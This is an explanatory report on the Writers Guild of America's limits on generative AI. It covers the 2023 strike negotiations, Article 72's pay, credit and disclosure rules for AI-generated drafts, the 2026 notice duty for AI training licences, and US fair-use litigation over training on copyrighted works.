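# The Writers Guild of America and its limits on generative AI

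## Why did AI become an issue in the 2023 writers' strike?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers in the United States. It consists of two affiliated unions, WGA West in Los Angeles and WGA East in New York, which elect their own leaders but bargain together. In 2023 they represented about 11,500 writers, who were on strike from May 2 until late September. The dispute was largely about pay, staffing and the economics of streaming. Rules on artificial intelligence looked like one of the guild's lesser demands when the strike began but became its rallying cry, according to *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023).

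The guild negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. They renew an industry-wide contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), roughly every three years. Either side may open talks by written notice 60 to 90 days before the contract expires, and negotiations must then start within 30 days, according to the contract text in the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023). The MBA sets minimum terms, and writers with enough standing negotiate for more. Guild members may work only for companies that have signed it, according to WGA West's *Screenwriters Handbook* (2025), so a clause on AI in the MBA binds every company that wants to hire a guild writer.

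### How a screenwriter earns money and credit

If a studio hires Ana to write an original thriller, dislikes the result, and hires Ben to rewrite it, the studio owes each of them at least the guild minimum for their job. The figures below are for higher-budget films and come from WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) for the first year of the 2020 contract and WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* for the first period of the 2023 contract.

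| Job | May 2020 – May 2021 | Sept 2023 – May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, without a treatment | $106,571 | $117,279 |
| Screenplay from existing material, without a treatment | $87,191 | $95,951 |
| Rewrite | $38,759 | $42,653 |
| Polish | $19,380 | $21,328 |

At the older rates, Ana earns at least $106,571 and Ben at least $38,759, about 36 percent as much. The later rates are higher, but the ratio is the same. If the studio had given Ana a novel to adapt, her minimum would have been about $19,000 lower, because she would not have invented the story. Anything a company gives a writer to work from is called "assigned material", and it can lower the fee.

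Credit follows separate rules, in which the key term is "source material". WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual* defines this as earlier work that underlies the script and was either already published or exploited, such as a novel or a produced play, or originated outside the guild's jurisdiction. Ana's draft is assigned material for Ben, but it is not source material because she wrote it under the MBA. She and Ben therefore compete for credit as fellow writers of the film. The studio proposes the credits after filming. If Ana or Ben objects and they cannot agree, three anonymous guild members read the drafts and decide.

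A good deal of money depends on that decision. Credited writers receive residuals, payments for the reuse of a film or programme after its first showing. By the AMPTP's figures, the residuals on one episode of a one-hour Netflix or Amazon series came to $72,000 over three years under the formula in force in 2023.

However, neither Ana nor Ben will own the script. Under US copyright law, a "work made for hire" belongs from the start to the party that commissioned it. The court in *Horror Inc. v. Miller*, a dispute over who owned a screenplay, observed that written work-for-hire agreements are the norm in the film industry. Under this arrangement, which the screenwriter John August has called "weird legal judo," the corporation becomes the author and the writer keeps certain rights by contract.

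For a cinema film, these "separated rights" include the right to publish the script and, after a waiting period, to stage it as a play. The writer also gets payments for sequels, the first chance to rewrite a script they sold, and a two-year window to buy back an original script that nobody has produced within five years. To qualify, a writer must have written an original story and received a story credit or a full "Written by" credit. According to WGA East's *Separated Rights*, "original" excludes story material that someone has already published or produced and story material that the company acquired outside the guild's jurisdiction. A writer who starts from such material can qualify only by turning it into a substantially new and different story.

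If the studio used a text generator instead of Ana, it could prompt a model for a thriller, get a poor but complete screenplay, and hire Ben to fix it. If the draft counted as a screenplay like any other, Ben would be doing a rewrite for a minimum of $38,759, and no guild member would collect the $106,571. Because the draft came from outside the guild's jurisdiction, the studio could also call it source material. That would weaken Ben's claim to the story credit, the separated rights, and any residuals that depended on the credit, even if he had replaced nearly every line.

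In *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, Reynolds describes writers who feared in 2023 that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, at a lower rate. The writers were predicting what companies might do, but the contract would have given companies a reason to hand a writer a bad machine draft even if it saved the writer no work. The lower rate matters most to writers who work at or near the minimum, since those with more bargaining power can insist on a better fee whatever the studio hands them.

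### Three demands and an offer of meetings

When the old contract ran out on May 1, 2023, the guild published a sheet setting its proposals beside the companies' offers. On AI, the WGA (2023) asked for three rules on work under the MBA:

- AI may not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for scripts, stories, treatments and other covered writing.
- AI output may not serve as source material.
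- Nobody may use material covered by the MBA to train AI, that is, to adjust a model on existing scripts so that it can produce new text.

The first two proposals address the case of Ben and the machine draft. The third covers the use of scripts that writers have already delivered and that companies mostly own. The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

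The guild wanted to agree on terms for using AI before the companies' practices became established. It did not oppose the software itself. "We're not totally against AI," Michael Winship, the president of WGA East, said that week in a report carried by Fortune (2023), though he added that too many people were using it against writers and that they were violating copyright.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five months before the strike. Coyle reported that the studios told the guild it was too early to deal with AI in this round and that they would rather wait until 2026. The companies gave fuller reasons in a May 4 statement, AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They argued that writers themselves wanted to use AI without changing how the guild determines credits, which was complicated because AI material cannot be copyrighted. This worried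 the companies at least as much as the writers, since a studio needs to own its scripts. The companies also pointed out that the MBA already defined a writer as a person and excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material, so a machine could not receive a writing credit anyway.

This last argument was correct but did not help Ben much. His problem was the size of his fee and the standing of the draft he started from, not losing his screen credit to the model, and the definition of a writer settled neither. If anything, the definition made matters worse for him, because a draft without a "writer" falls outside the guild's jurisdiction, which is one way a draft can become source material.

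The request for time had a better basis, because in the spring of 2023 nobody knew how good these systems would become or how the courts would treat them. But the same uncertainty made a three-year wait look dangerous to the writers, since annual meetings would have obliged the companies only to talk. Reynolds quotes Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the guild's bargaining committee, who thought the companies might conclude "we don't need you" before the next negotiation in 2026.

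AI was one short entry near the end of the May 1 sheet, and most of the rest concerned money and jobs. The guild sought rises in minimum pay of 6, 5 and 5 percent over three years, and the companies offered 4, 3 and 2. It also asked for a residual that would grow with a programme's streaming audience, and for a minimum of six to twelve writers on each series, depending on the number of episodes. The AMPTP refused to make a counteroffer on either, and called the staffing plan a hiring quota. The guild valued its whole package at $429 million a year and the companies' offer at $86 million. These demands followed years of falling pay. LAist's *WGA Says Studios Are Trying To Get Striking Writers To 'Cave'* reported the guild's estimate that average pay, after inflation, had dropped 14 percent in five years. Two weeks before the contract expired, members voted 98 percent in favour of authorising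 a strike. It seems unlikely that they would have gone on strike over the AI clause alone.

### The AI talks during the strike

The companies were willing to negotiate over AI before they would negotiate over most other issues. On August 4 the AMPTP's president, Carol Lombardini, met the guild's negotiators to discuss restarting talks. According to WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023), she was willing to talk about AI but not about preserving writers' rooms or tying residuals to success. One likely reason is that a promise about AI-written drafts would have cost the companies little in 2023, when few studios were using them, whereas minimum staffing would have added to the budget of the next series they made.

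The AMPTP (2023) followed with a full offer on August 11, the 102nd day of the strike, and made it public on August 22. Its AI terms addressed Ben's situation almost point by point. Because generative AI is not a person, its output would not count as literary material. If a company gave a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, it would have to pay the fee for a screenplay with no assigned material. The company could not treat the draft as source material when the guild decided credit, or use it to deny the writer separated rights. It would have to disclose that AI had produced the text, and it could not require a writer to use AI.

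In May the guild had asked to bar AI from writing scripts. The offer instead let companies generate as many scripts as they liked, but they would save nothing on the writer's minimum by doing so. The protection also covered only AI text that nobody had previously published or exploited. To show that the offer was generous, the AMPTP said that a guild writer who received a script by a British writer working outside the MBA had less protection. That comparison seems to support the guild's original complaint, because without a special rule companies could presumably have treated a machine draft like any other outside script, and the writer would have borne the loss.

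The guild answered with its own proposals on August 15, and the two sides exchanged proposed contract language on AI on August 16 and 17. On August 22 four studio chiefs joined Lombardini at a meeting that the guild described as an attempt to make it give in. The AMPTP released its offer to the press the same night. Two days later the guild's negotiating committee set out its objections for members in WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023). It acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI but objected, for example, that the companies still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI to write new material.

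By late August the disagreement over AI had narrowed. The companies had addressed most of the guild's concerns about fees, credit and separated rights, but had conceded nothing on training. In a statement of September 8, the AMPTP (2023) said the sides were close on AI and complained that the guild had not answered its request to identify any remaining gaps in the offer. The guild may not have replied in the private negotiations, but it had already named training as a gap in its letter of August 24. The assurances the AMPTP listed in September covered pay, credit and separated rights, but did not mention training.

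The language on AI was still a sticking point in the last week of bargaining, according to Coyle. The parties reached a tentative agreement on Sunday, September 24. It kept the core of the August terms on AI-written drafts and left AI training unresolved, with the guild reserving the right to argue that the contract or other law forbids it. Much of the settlement concerned pay and staffing. The WGA (2023) valued the deal at $233 million a year, somewhat less than halfway from the companies' May offer to the guild's demand. The main pay rises, of 5, 4 and 3.5 percent, were those the AMPTP had offered on August 11. The guild's gains after that date included firm staffing minimums of three to six writers for most series and a bonus for the most-watched streaming programmes.

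On Tuesday, September 26, the board of WGA West and the council of WGA East voted unanimously to recommend the contract and to end the strike at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time the next morning, according to WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023). Accounts of the strike's length differ because some count to the tentative agreement and others to the last full day of the strike. If May 2 is day 1, the agreement came on day 146, the figure in Jacobin's *With Their Five-Month Strike, Hollywood Writers Scored a Historic Victory* (2023). The last full day was day 148, the guild's own count and the usual one.

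Writers could return to work before they voted on the contract. Voting ran from October 2 to October 9. In *2023 MBA Ratified*, the presidents of the two branches, Stiehm and Cullen (2023), announced that the contract had passed with 8,435 votes in favour and 90 against, a 99 percent majority. It would run until May 1, 2026.

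## What do the 2023 terms require, and what do they still allow?

Article 72 of the MBA contains the 2023 settlement's AI terms. The WGA (2023) and the AMPTP set it out in seven paragraphs, A to G, in their memorandum of agreement of September 25. Paragraphs A to E cover writing, F covers AI training, and G covers meetings between the guild and the companies. The memorandum for the 2026 contract (WGA, 2026) amended only G, so the rules on writing keep their 2023 wording.

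Paragraph A defines generative AI (GAI) as AI that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content, including written material. Its examples are ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the technology behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and programs with operational or analytical functions. The parties acknowledged that definitions vary and agreed only on what the term "generally" refers to, so the guild and a company could still disagree about whether a particular product counts as GAI.

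Under paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a "writer", and nothing either one produces counts as literary material. The companies had already taken this position in May 2023.

Paragraph C provides the practical protection. It applies when a company gives a writer unpublished and unexploited text produced by generative AI and tells the writer to base literary material on it. It keeps the terms of the companies' August offer on disclosure, pay, credit and separated rights.

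### Companies may still generate scripts

The WGA (2023) put the result more strongly in its summary for members: "AI can't write or rewrite literary material." LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry* also reported that the agreement ruled out AI as a writer or rewriter. A reader could easily conclude that studios may not use AI to generate scripts.

The guild did not get the ban it had sought, and nothing in Article 72 forbids a company from prompting a model for a screenplay. The guild's summary is true only by definition, because the contract does not call anything a model writes "literary material". The guild warned in the same summary that the memorandum's wording controls if the two differ. Its current web page, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more careful, saying that AI output cannot be considered literary material.

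A company that hires a guild writer to work on an AI-generated draft can't use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. In the contract's example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and nothing else, and asks for a rewrite. Writer A is in the same position as Ben in the earlier example. The company must pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional sum for a screenplay with no assigned material. For a film that costs $5 million or more, these are $103,822 and $23,077 in AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). The total is $126,899, the same amount that the WGA's current schedule lists for an original screenplay without a treatment.

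The table compares that fee with what A could have received if the AI draft had counted as an ordinary script. The rates apply from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2027.

| Minimum fee | Film costing $5 million or more | Film costing less |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay with no assigned material (A's fee under Article 72) | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Difference | $80,747 | $31,717 |

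A's fee is 2.75 times the rewrite fee on the more expensive film and about double on the cheaper one. The 2026 contract narrows the gap somewhat by introducing a minimum of $57,500 on higher-budget films for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. A bad machine draft may well need such a rewrite, but the rate applies only if the writer's contract uses the term. Even then, A would earn $69,399 more under Article 72.

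The company then hires Writer B to rewrite A's script for the ordinary rewrite minimum of $46,152. Together, the two writers cost the company at least $173,051, the same as if A had started from a blank page. If the company had paid A only the rewrite minimum too, the total would have been $92,304.

The contract's second example applies the same logic to television. If a company gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay (a television script), it must pay for both story and teleplay. For a one-hour network programme in prime time, the fee is now $47,460, instead of $31,225 for the teleplay alone.

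For screenwriters who earn well above these minimums, the rules on credit and separated rights may matter more than the pay rule. The examples also leave open whether the company owes A a second job on the script. According to the WGA's (2026) summary of the 2026 contract, a company must guarantee a second job to anyone it hires to write a first draft at up to 225 percent of the minimum. The guild regards a writer in A's position as the first writer of the screenplay, so it could argue that this guarantee covers A.

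### Who decides whether a writer uses AI

Under paragraphs D and E, a writer who wants to use generative AI must get the company's consent and follow its policies, for example on privacy, security and copyright. The company can refuse, and it can reject a particular use that might weaken its copyright in the script. The same policies apply when the company buys a script from a professional writer.

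The company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program like ChatGPT to write literary material, but it may require the use of GAI tools that do not generate written material, such as a plagiarism detector.

The consent rule gives companies some control over where their scripts end up. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, warns that some public chatbots' terms may let developers train on whatever a user uploads. It advises writers to check with their employers, whose policies on uploading scripts to outside models may differ.

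Under paragraph E, a company cannot make a writer prompt ChatGPT. Under paragraph C, however, the company can prompt ChatGPT and instruct the writer to work from the result. A writer who objects to AI drafts altogether would have to turn the job down.

If the company agrees to a writer's use of AI, the resulting script counts as literary material even if it contains AI-generated passages, so the writer does not have to argue over how many lines the AI wrote. However, the next writer on the script may not learn that AI was used. Suppose A writes a script with ChatGPT and the company passes it to B. Because the contract treats the whole script as A's work and not as something GAI "produced", paragraph C does not clearly entitle B to be told about ChatGPT.

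The guild reads the disclosure duty more broadly than Paragraph C, which mentions only text that the company tells a writer to use as the basis for writing. According to the guild's summary, companies must also disclose material that incorporates AI-generated text, and its guide extends the duty to AI-generated notes on a script. A company could argue that Paragraph C doesn't cover notes.

### Ways around the rules

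An AI-written novel that a company has already published falls outside paragraph C. If the company hired a writer to adapt it, the novel could count against the writer's pay, credit and separated rights like any other book. The writer's minimum pay on a higher-budget film would fall by $23,077. The company would also have no duty to tell the writer that AI wrote the novel, at least under Article 72.

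The parties anticipated this, and the companies promised not to publish or exploit GAI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". The guild would therefore have to show why a company had published the text. A studio that put an AI novella on an obscure website a week before hiring a screenwriter would have trouble justifying the publication, but one that had sold the book to thousands of readers probably would not. The promise binds only the companies, so if an unrelated publisher brought out an AI-written bestseller, a studio could presumably buy the film rights without breaking it.

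The terms are also unclear about AI-generated images. Midjourney and Dall-E appear in the definition of GAI, but the pay and credit rules refer to "written material". If a studio gave a writer AI-generated storyboards and asked for a script, those rules would not clearly cover the storyboards.

The terms also don't cover drafts that never reach a writer, a gap that involves more money. Suppose a studio would once have commissioned five original screenplays in the hope of filming one. At the current minimum for higher-budget films, they would cost $634,495. If the studio instead generates five drafts and hires one writer to rework the best, it pays $126,899, and four writers get no work. This breaks no rule in Article 72. If a model wrote a script that needed no rewriting, the studio would owe nobody a fee under the article, because paragraph C requires payment only once a company gives the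 text to a writer. The same contract's staffing minimums give most television series some separate protection, but they don't cover films. The companies also had their own reason to avoid purely AI-written scripts, since they had acknowledged in May 2023 that they could not copyright them.

For work outside the MBA, the guild negotiates terms for animated projects separately and offers special agreements for video games, podcasts and informational programmes. Article 72 does not bind companies that have never signed the MBA. But if one of them sold an unpublished AI draft to a studio that had signed, paragraph C should apply once the studio gave the draft to a guild writer, because its wording covers AI text regardless of who generated it.

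All this supports the more basic criticism that Article 72 presupposes AI use. Both of the contract's examples begin with a company handing over AI-generated text, and setting terms for a practice can make it seem normal. In *Why Studio Transparency Is Critical to Resolving WGA Battle Over AI*, published in June 2023, before the deal, the law firm Weil assumed that Hollywood would use AI writing in some capacity and argued that studios should disclose it. A writer who wanted AI kept out of screenwriting could fairly complain that the guild ended up bargaining on the same assumption.

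Under the 2023 terms, a company essentially cannot use an AI draft to pay a writer less. Reynolds judged in October 2023 that the guild appeared to have met many of its objectives. *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), from the think tank Brookings, went further and called the outcome a "remarkable victory". The rule seems right for the case that worried writers most in 2023, a cheap rewrite of a machine draft, but it is much less convincing for the four writers whom the studio never hires.

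### How would the guild discover a breach?

A writer who receives a script as an ordinary file cannot easily tell whether a person wrote it. The disclosure rule therefore depends on the company's honesty and on what the company knows, since an outside author could pass off a machine draft as their own. Article 72 does not give the guild a right to inspect a studio's software or its prompts. Credit arbitration might not reveal the draft either, because companies must give the arbiters the participants' writing and any available source material, and an unpublished AI draft does not count as either one.

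Under the 2023 terms, Paragraph G requires each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild requests it, to discuss how the company uses and intends to use GAI in development and production. The companies had offered annual meetings before the strike. The talks are subject to confidentiality agreements. The paragraph also preserves the guild's right under the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on private-sector unions, to seek information it needs to enforce the article. That right may be more useful than a general meeting when the guild suspects a particular studio of violating the article. The 2026 amendment kept both provisions and added a duty to notify the guild of certain licences for AI training.

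Article 72 sets no penalty of its own. If the guild proved in arbitration that a studio had hidden an AI draft and paid A only for a rewrite, the studio would owe A the missing $80,747. The MBA adds interest of 1.5 percent a month on late pay, or about $1,211 a month here. If the arbitrator ordered nothing more, the deterrent would be weak, because a studio that expected to escape notice most of the time would lose little when caught. The studio might worry more about embarrassment or about whether it owned the script.

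Much of the enforcement therefore falls to writers. The guild asks members who encounter AI in their covered work to report it to its research department. WGA West has appointed an AI Advisory Committee to follow members' experiences. In December 2025, WGA West also held an online session on disclosure, pay and credit, announced in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The record to late 2026

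The guild has reported no breach so far. *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, a 2025 article in its magazine, Written By, reports that the guild had met individually with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the guild was relying largely on what studios chose to tell it and what members happened to notice.

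In March 2026, shortly before the next round of bargaining, the guild's negotiators told The Hollywood Reporter that "those specific protections we won have held up," in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. They added that the studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. The negotiators had an interest in presenting the 2023 strike as a success, but they were also about to ask for more on AI, and a list of violations would have helped their case.

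There seems to be no publicly reported grievance or arbitration under Article 72. The WGA's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, lists letters, court filings and bills the guild has supported, but no such case. A privately settled dispute might leave no public record.

The guild warns members about uses of AI outside the script itself, which are harder to police. These include AI-generated notes and AI transcription of pitch meetings, where writers describe a project they hope to sell. The guild tells writers to refuse transcription because a transcript would effectively give the company written material for free. It is unclear how common either practice has become.

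Even if studios have avoided AI drafts, Article 72 may not be the reason. They could have avoided them because of worries about copyright or because the drafts were poor.

The effect on jobs is even harder to establish, because film and television work has shrunk for other reasons. When the WGA explained the strain on its health fund in 2026, it attributed the loss of jobs to an industry contraction. That July, it sued over Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Brothers, arguing that the merged company would suppress writers' wages and reduce output, according to a report in Techdirt's *writers guild* archive.

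If the guild was right in 2025 that studios were not using AI to write, AI drafts can explain little of the decline up to that point. AI may still have had less visible effects. A studio that orders fewer scripts because its executives try out ideas on a chatbot would look the same in the employment figures as one that is cutting its budget. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how many AI drafts and outlines studios generate and discard, but the 2023 terms don't require companies to discuss their use of AI outside confidential meetings with the guild.

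## May companies train AI on writers' scripts, and must writers be paid?

The MBA settles neither question. The WGA sought a ban on training in 2023 but did not get one. In paragraph F of Article 72, both sides acknowledge that the law is uncertain and keep whatever rights they already had, so each can still argue its case. In 2026 the guild asked for payment but did not get it, gaining instead the right to be told about certain licences.

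### Who can object to training?

If an AI developer copies Ana's thriller without permission, she can't sue for infringement, because the studio owns the copyright. Written By gives this as the reason the guild has pressed studio chiefs to act against AI developers.

Ana may hold separated rights, but for a cinema film none of them clearly covers training a model. Television writers have a better argument, because the creator of an original programme keeps a broader set of rights. Ben, who only rewrote Ana's script, may have no separated rights at all. The guild could also argue that the MBA limits what a studio may do with a script, but that argument works only against companies that signed it, and OpenAI did not.

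The guild therefore mostly needs the studios to sue outside developers. On December 11, 2024, it wrote to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, urging them to stop the "theft" of writers' work. The Atlantic had reported a month earlier that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and other developers had trained models on a dataset of subtitles from tens of thousands of films and television episodes.

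The letter also argued that, under the MBA, studios hold some writers' reserved rights in trust. The guild said those rights include the right to train AI on the work, so the studios have a duty to defend them. The claim that the reserved rights cover AI training is doubtful, because the parties reserved them to writers long before anybody could train a language model on a script. A studio would probably answer that training is just another use of the script it bought. No arbitrator appears to have ruled on the point.

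Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The complaints centred on pictures of the studios' characters, not on screenplays.

The guild has also lobbied for disclosure, since people can't object to training they don't know about. In October 2023, weeks after the strike, its two branches filed a joint comment in the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI, and more than 400 members sent their own. The guild later endorsed the federal Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, introduced by Adam Schiff in April 2024, which would make developers disclose every copyrighted work in their training data. In California it supported Assembly Bill 412, introduced in February 2025, which would require developers to tell copyright owners how they had used their material. Neither bill would get Ana paid. The California bill would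 do little for her directly, because the studio owns the copyright, but the federal bill might at least let her find out that a developer had used her script.

### The Disney deal and the 2026 negotiations

Exactly a year after the guild's letter, Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The guild said that Disney appeared to sanction the theft of its members' work, and that it would question Disney about the terms. The partnership ended within months, when OpenAI shut Sora down.

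Shortly before contract talks opened in March 2026, the guild's negotiators said they wanted something like residuals for writers whose work companies used to train AI, The A.V. Club reported. This was more modest than the ban the guild sought in 2023, because writers would be paid only if the training went ahead.

The companies refused to set a rate for AI licensing. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, people with knowledge of the talks said the AMPTP saw no need for one while no studio was about to sign a licence. The AMPTP pointed to the failed Disney deal as evidence that studios had not made AI licensing a real source of revenue, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*. A rate would have cost the studios nothing if they had no licences to sell, but they may have been reluctant to fix a price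 for four years in a market that barely existed.

The guild had little room to hold out, because its health fund had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years. The two sides reached a deal on April 4 after three weeks of talks. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million over the life of the contract, $280 million of it in new money from the companies. In return, as WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* states, the guild accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three. Members ratified the contract in late April, and it runs until May 1, 2030.

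The Ankler's *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn't* (2026) argued that the guild had put off dealing with the problem in 2023 and had now "done it again". John August, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, defended the contract as a deal "to secure the future of our health plan". According to TheWrap, the guild had also concluded that advances in AI since 2023 largely did not require changes to its existing protections.

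That defence is reasonable for the rules on AI-written drafts, since the guild knew of no studio that had broken them. It is much weaker for training, where there was no protection to preserve. The contract's longer term also means the guild may have to wait until 2030 to bargain for a payment again.

### When must a studio tell the guild about a licence?

The new duty is in paragraph G.2 of Article 72, which appears in the memorandum signed by the WGA (2026) and the AMPTP. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses literary material for AI training, but only if the licence meets all of these conditions:

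- The licensee is a third party that is not affiliated with the studio.
- The licence provides for compensation to the studio.
- The licensee will use the material to train a generative AI system that is public-facing and commercially available.
- The purpose is to create new outputs.

If the guild asks, the studio must meet with it to discuss the licence, subject to a confidentiality agreement. The conditions exclude many situations.

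| What happens to the scripts | Must the studio notify the guild under G.2? |
|---|---|
| An outside developer pays the studio to train a commercial chatbot on them | Yes |
| The studio trains its own model on them | No, because it grants no licence to a third party |
| The studio licenses them to an affiliated AI developer | No, because the developer is an affiliate |
| An outside developer uses them to build a private tool for the studio | No, because the system is not public-facing |
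| The studio gives them to an outside developer for nothing | No, because the studio receives no compensation |
| A developer copies them without permission | No, because there is no licence |

The exception for affiliates could matter a great deal because Amazon and Apple both develop AI models and have studio businesses covered by the contract. If Amazon's studio let Amazon's AI developers train a commercial chatbot on its scripts, G.2 would not require the studio to tell the guild. The guild might not learn of it at the twice-yearly meetings either, because those concern the use of generative AI in making films and programmes.

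In 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library for the studio's own use. Under the private-tool exception, a similar agreement today would probably fall outside G.2, even though such a model might compete more directly with Lionsgate's writers than a public chatbot would.

It is unclear whether G.2 would have covered the Disney deal. Disney licensed characters so that Sora's users could make videos of them, and such a licence does not necessarily permit training. Disney was also due to receive warrants to buy OpenAI shares, which a company might not accept as "compensation to be paid".

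When G.2 does apply, it entitles the guild to information but does not let it veto the licence. The duty to notify arises when a company "grants" a licence, and the paragraph sets no deadline, so the guild may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The parties must discuss "remuneration, if any", so the studio may offer none. In its summary for members, the WGA describes this as remuneration for writers, but the contract does not specify who would receive it.

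The same summary extends G.2 to licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts". But G.2 itself refers only to literary material, which normally means writing and not a finished film, and the memorandum's wording takes precedence over the summary. Suppose a studio licenses 500 finished episodes, but no scripts, to the developer of a video generator. The guild would argue that the episodes contain the scripts, since the actors speak the writers' dialogue. The studio could answer that it licensed recordings. The guild's argument is fair, but it would be stronger if the contract mentioned produced work, especially as the dataset behind the guild's 2024 letter consisted of subtitles.

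### The fight over fair use

A developer does not need a licence if its training counts as fair use, the doctrine under which US courts excuse some unauthorised copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Disputes over AI training have mainly concerned purpose and market effect. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

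By late 2025 two federal district courts in California had held, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training language models on books was fair use. But the judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey* the authors lost largely because they had offered little evidence of market harm, and the judge thought that large amounts of competing AI text might defeat fair use in other cases.

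On November 26, 2025, the guild joined the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and others in filing an amicus brief, or outsiders' brief, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to develop its own legal search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross, the first US appeals court decision on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

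Copyright owners welcomed the decision, as Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* shows. But the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported. Ross's product did not generate text, a limit that Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had noted before the ruling. The product also competed directly with Westlaw, so the case would help a studio more against a developer selling an automated screenwriter than against one selling a general chatbot.

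The larger test is *In re OpenAI*, in which Judge Sidney Stein in New York is presiding over about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs are book authors and news publishers, including The New York Times. Both sides have asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind him, because New York is in the Second Circuit.

The WGA joined two briefs supporting the plaintiffs in late October 2026, one with other entertainment unions and one with a group that included the AI Coalition for Data Integrity. The guild's website lists the Directors Guild of America (DGA) among the unions on the first brief, but the DGA probably did not sign. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) names only SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two writers' guilds, as do *Entertainment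 Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) and other reports.

The unions argued that unlicensed training harms the "countless professionals behind the work" as well as the companies that own it. This is surely the right point for a union to make, but it doesn't fit easily into a fair use analysis. The market-effect factor concerns the value of the copied work, and a writer can lose a future job without an old script losing value.

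The plaintiffs could get closer to the unions' concern by arguing "market dilution", the theory that AI output in general will crowd out human work. But in October, Stein struck out some of their evidence for it, a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI alleged that the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*.

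The US Justice Department took OpenAI's side on training. In a statement filed on September 1, it argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge a model's outputs separately (Sag, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). It also warned that compulsory payment would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. That argument concerns industrial policy and has little bearing on whether copying a particular book harmed its market. The statement does not bind Stein. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised key government agencies.

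Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes a more detailed case in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. His brief formally supports neither party. He argues that a developer copies works to learn statistical patterns, and that the finished model seldom reproduces any one work. Courts have not given owners a right to charge for transformative uses, so in his view a lost training fee does not count as market harm. He regards market dilution as speculation. He allows that using pirated copies could count against a developer that could reasonably have bought the works.

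Sag also thinks licensing the whole internet is impossible, because finding and paying each owner would usually cost more than the permission was worth. This argument seems persuasive for billions of web pages but less so for Hollywood, where a developer could negotiate with each of the handful of studios that control large libraries. Sag answers that deals with big owners show a market for access to valuable material, which is different from a market for permission to train on everything.

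The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. But that spring, the studios' negotiators had argued to the guild that licensing was too undeveloped to justify a payment for writers.

By mid-November Stein had accepted 56 amicus briefs but had not ruled, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). His decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models is fair use, and the losing side seems likely to appeal.

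### What would a win for copyright owners give writers?

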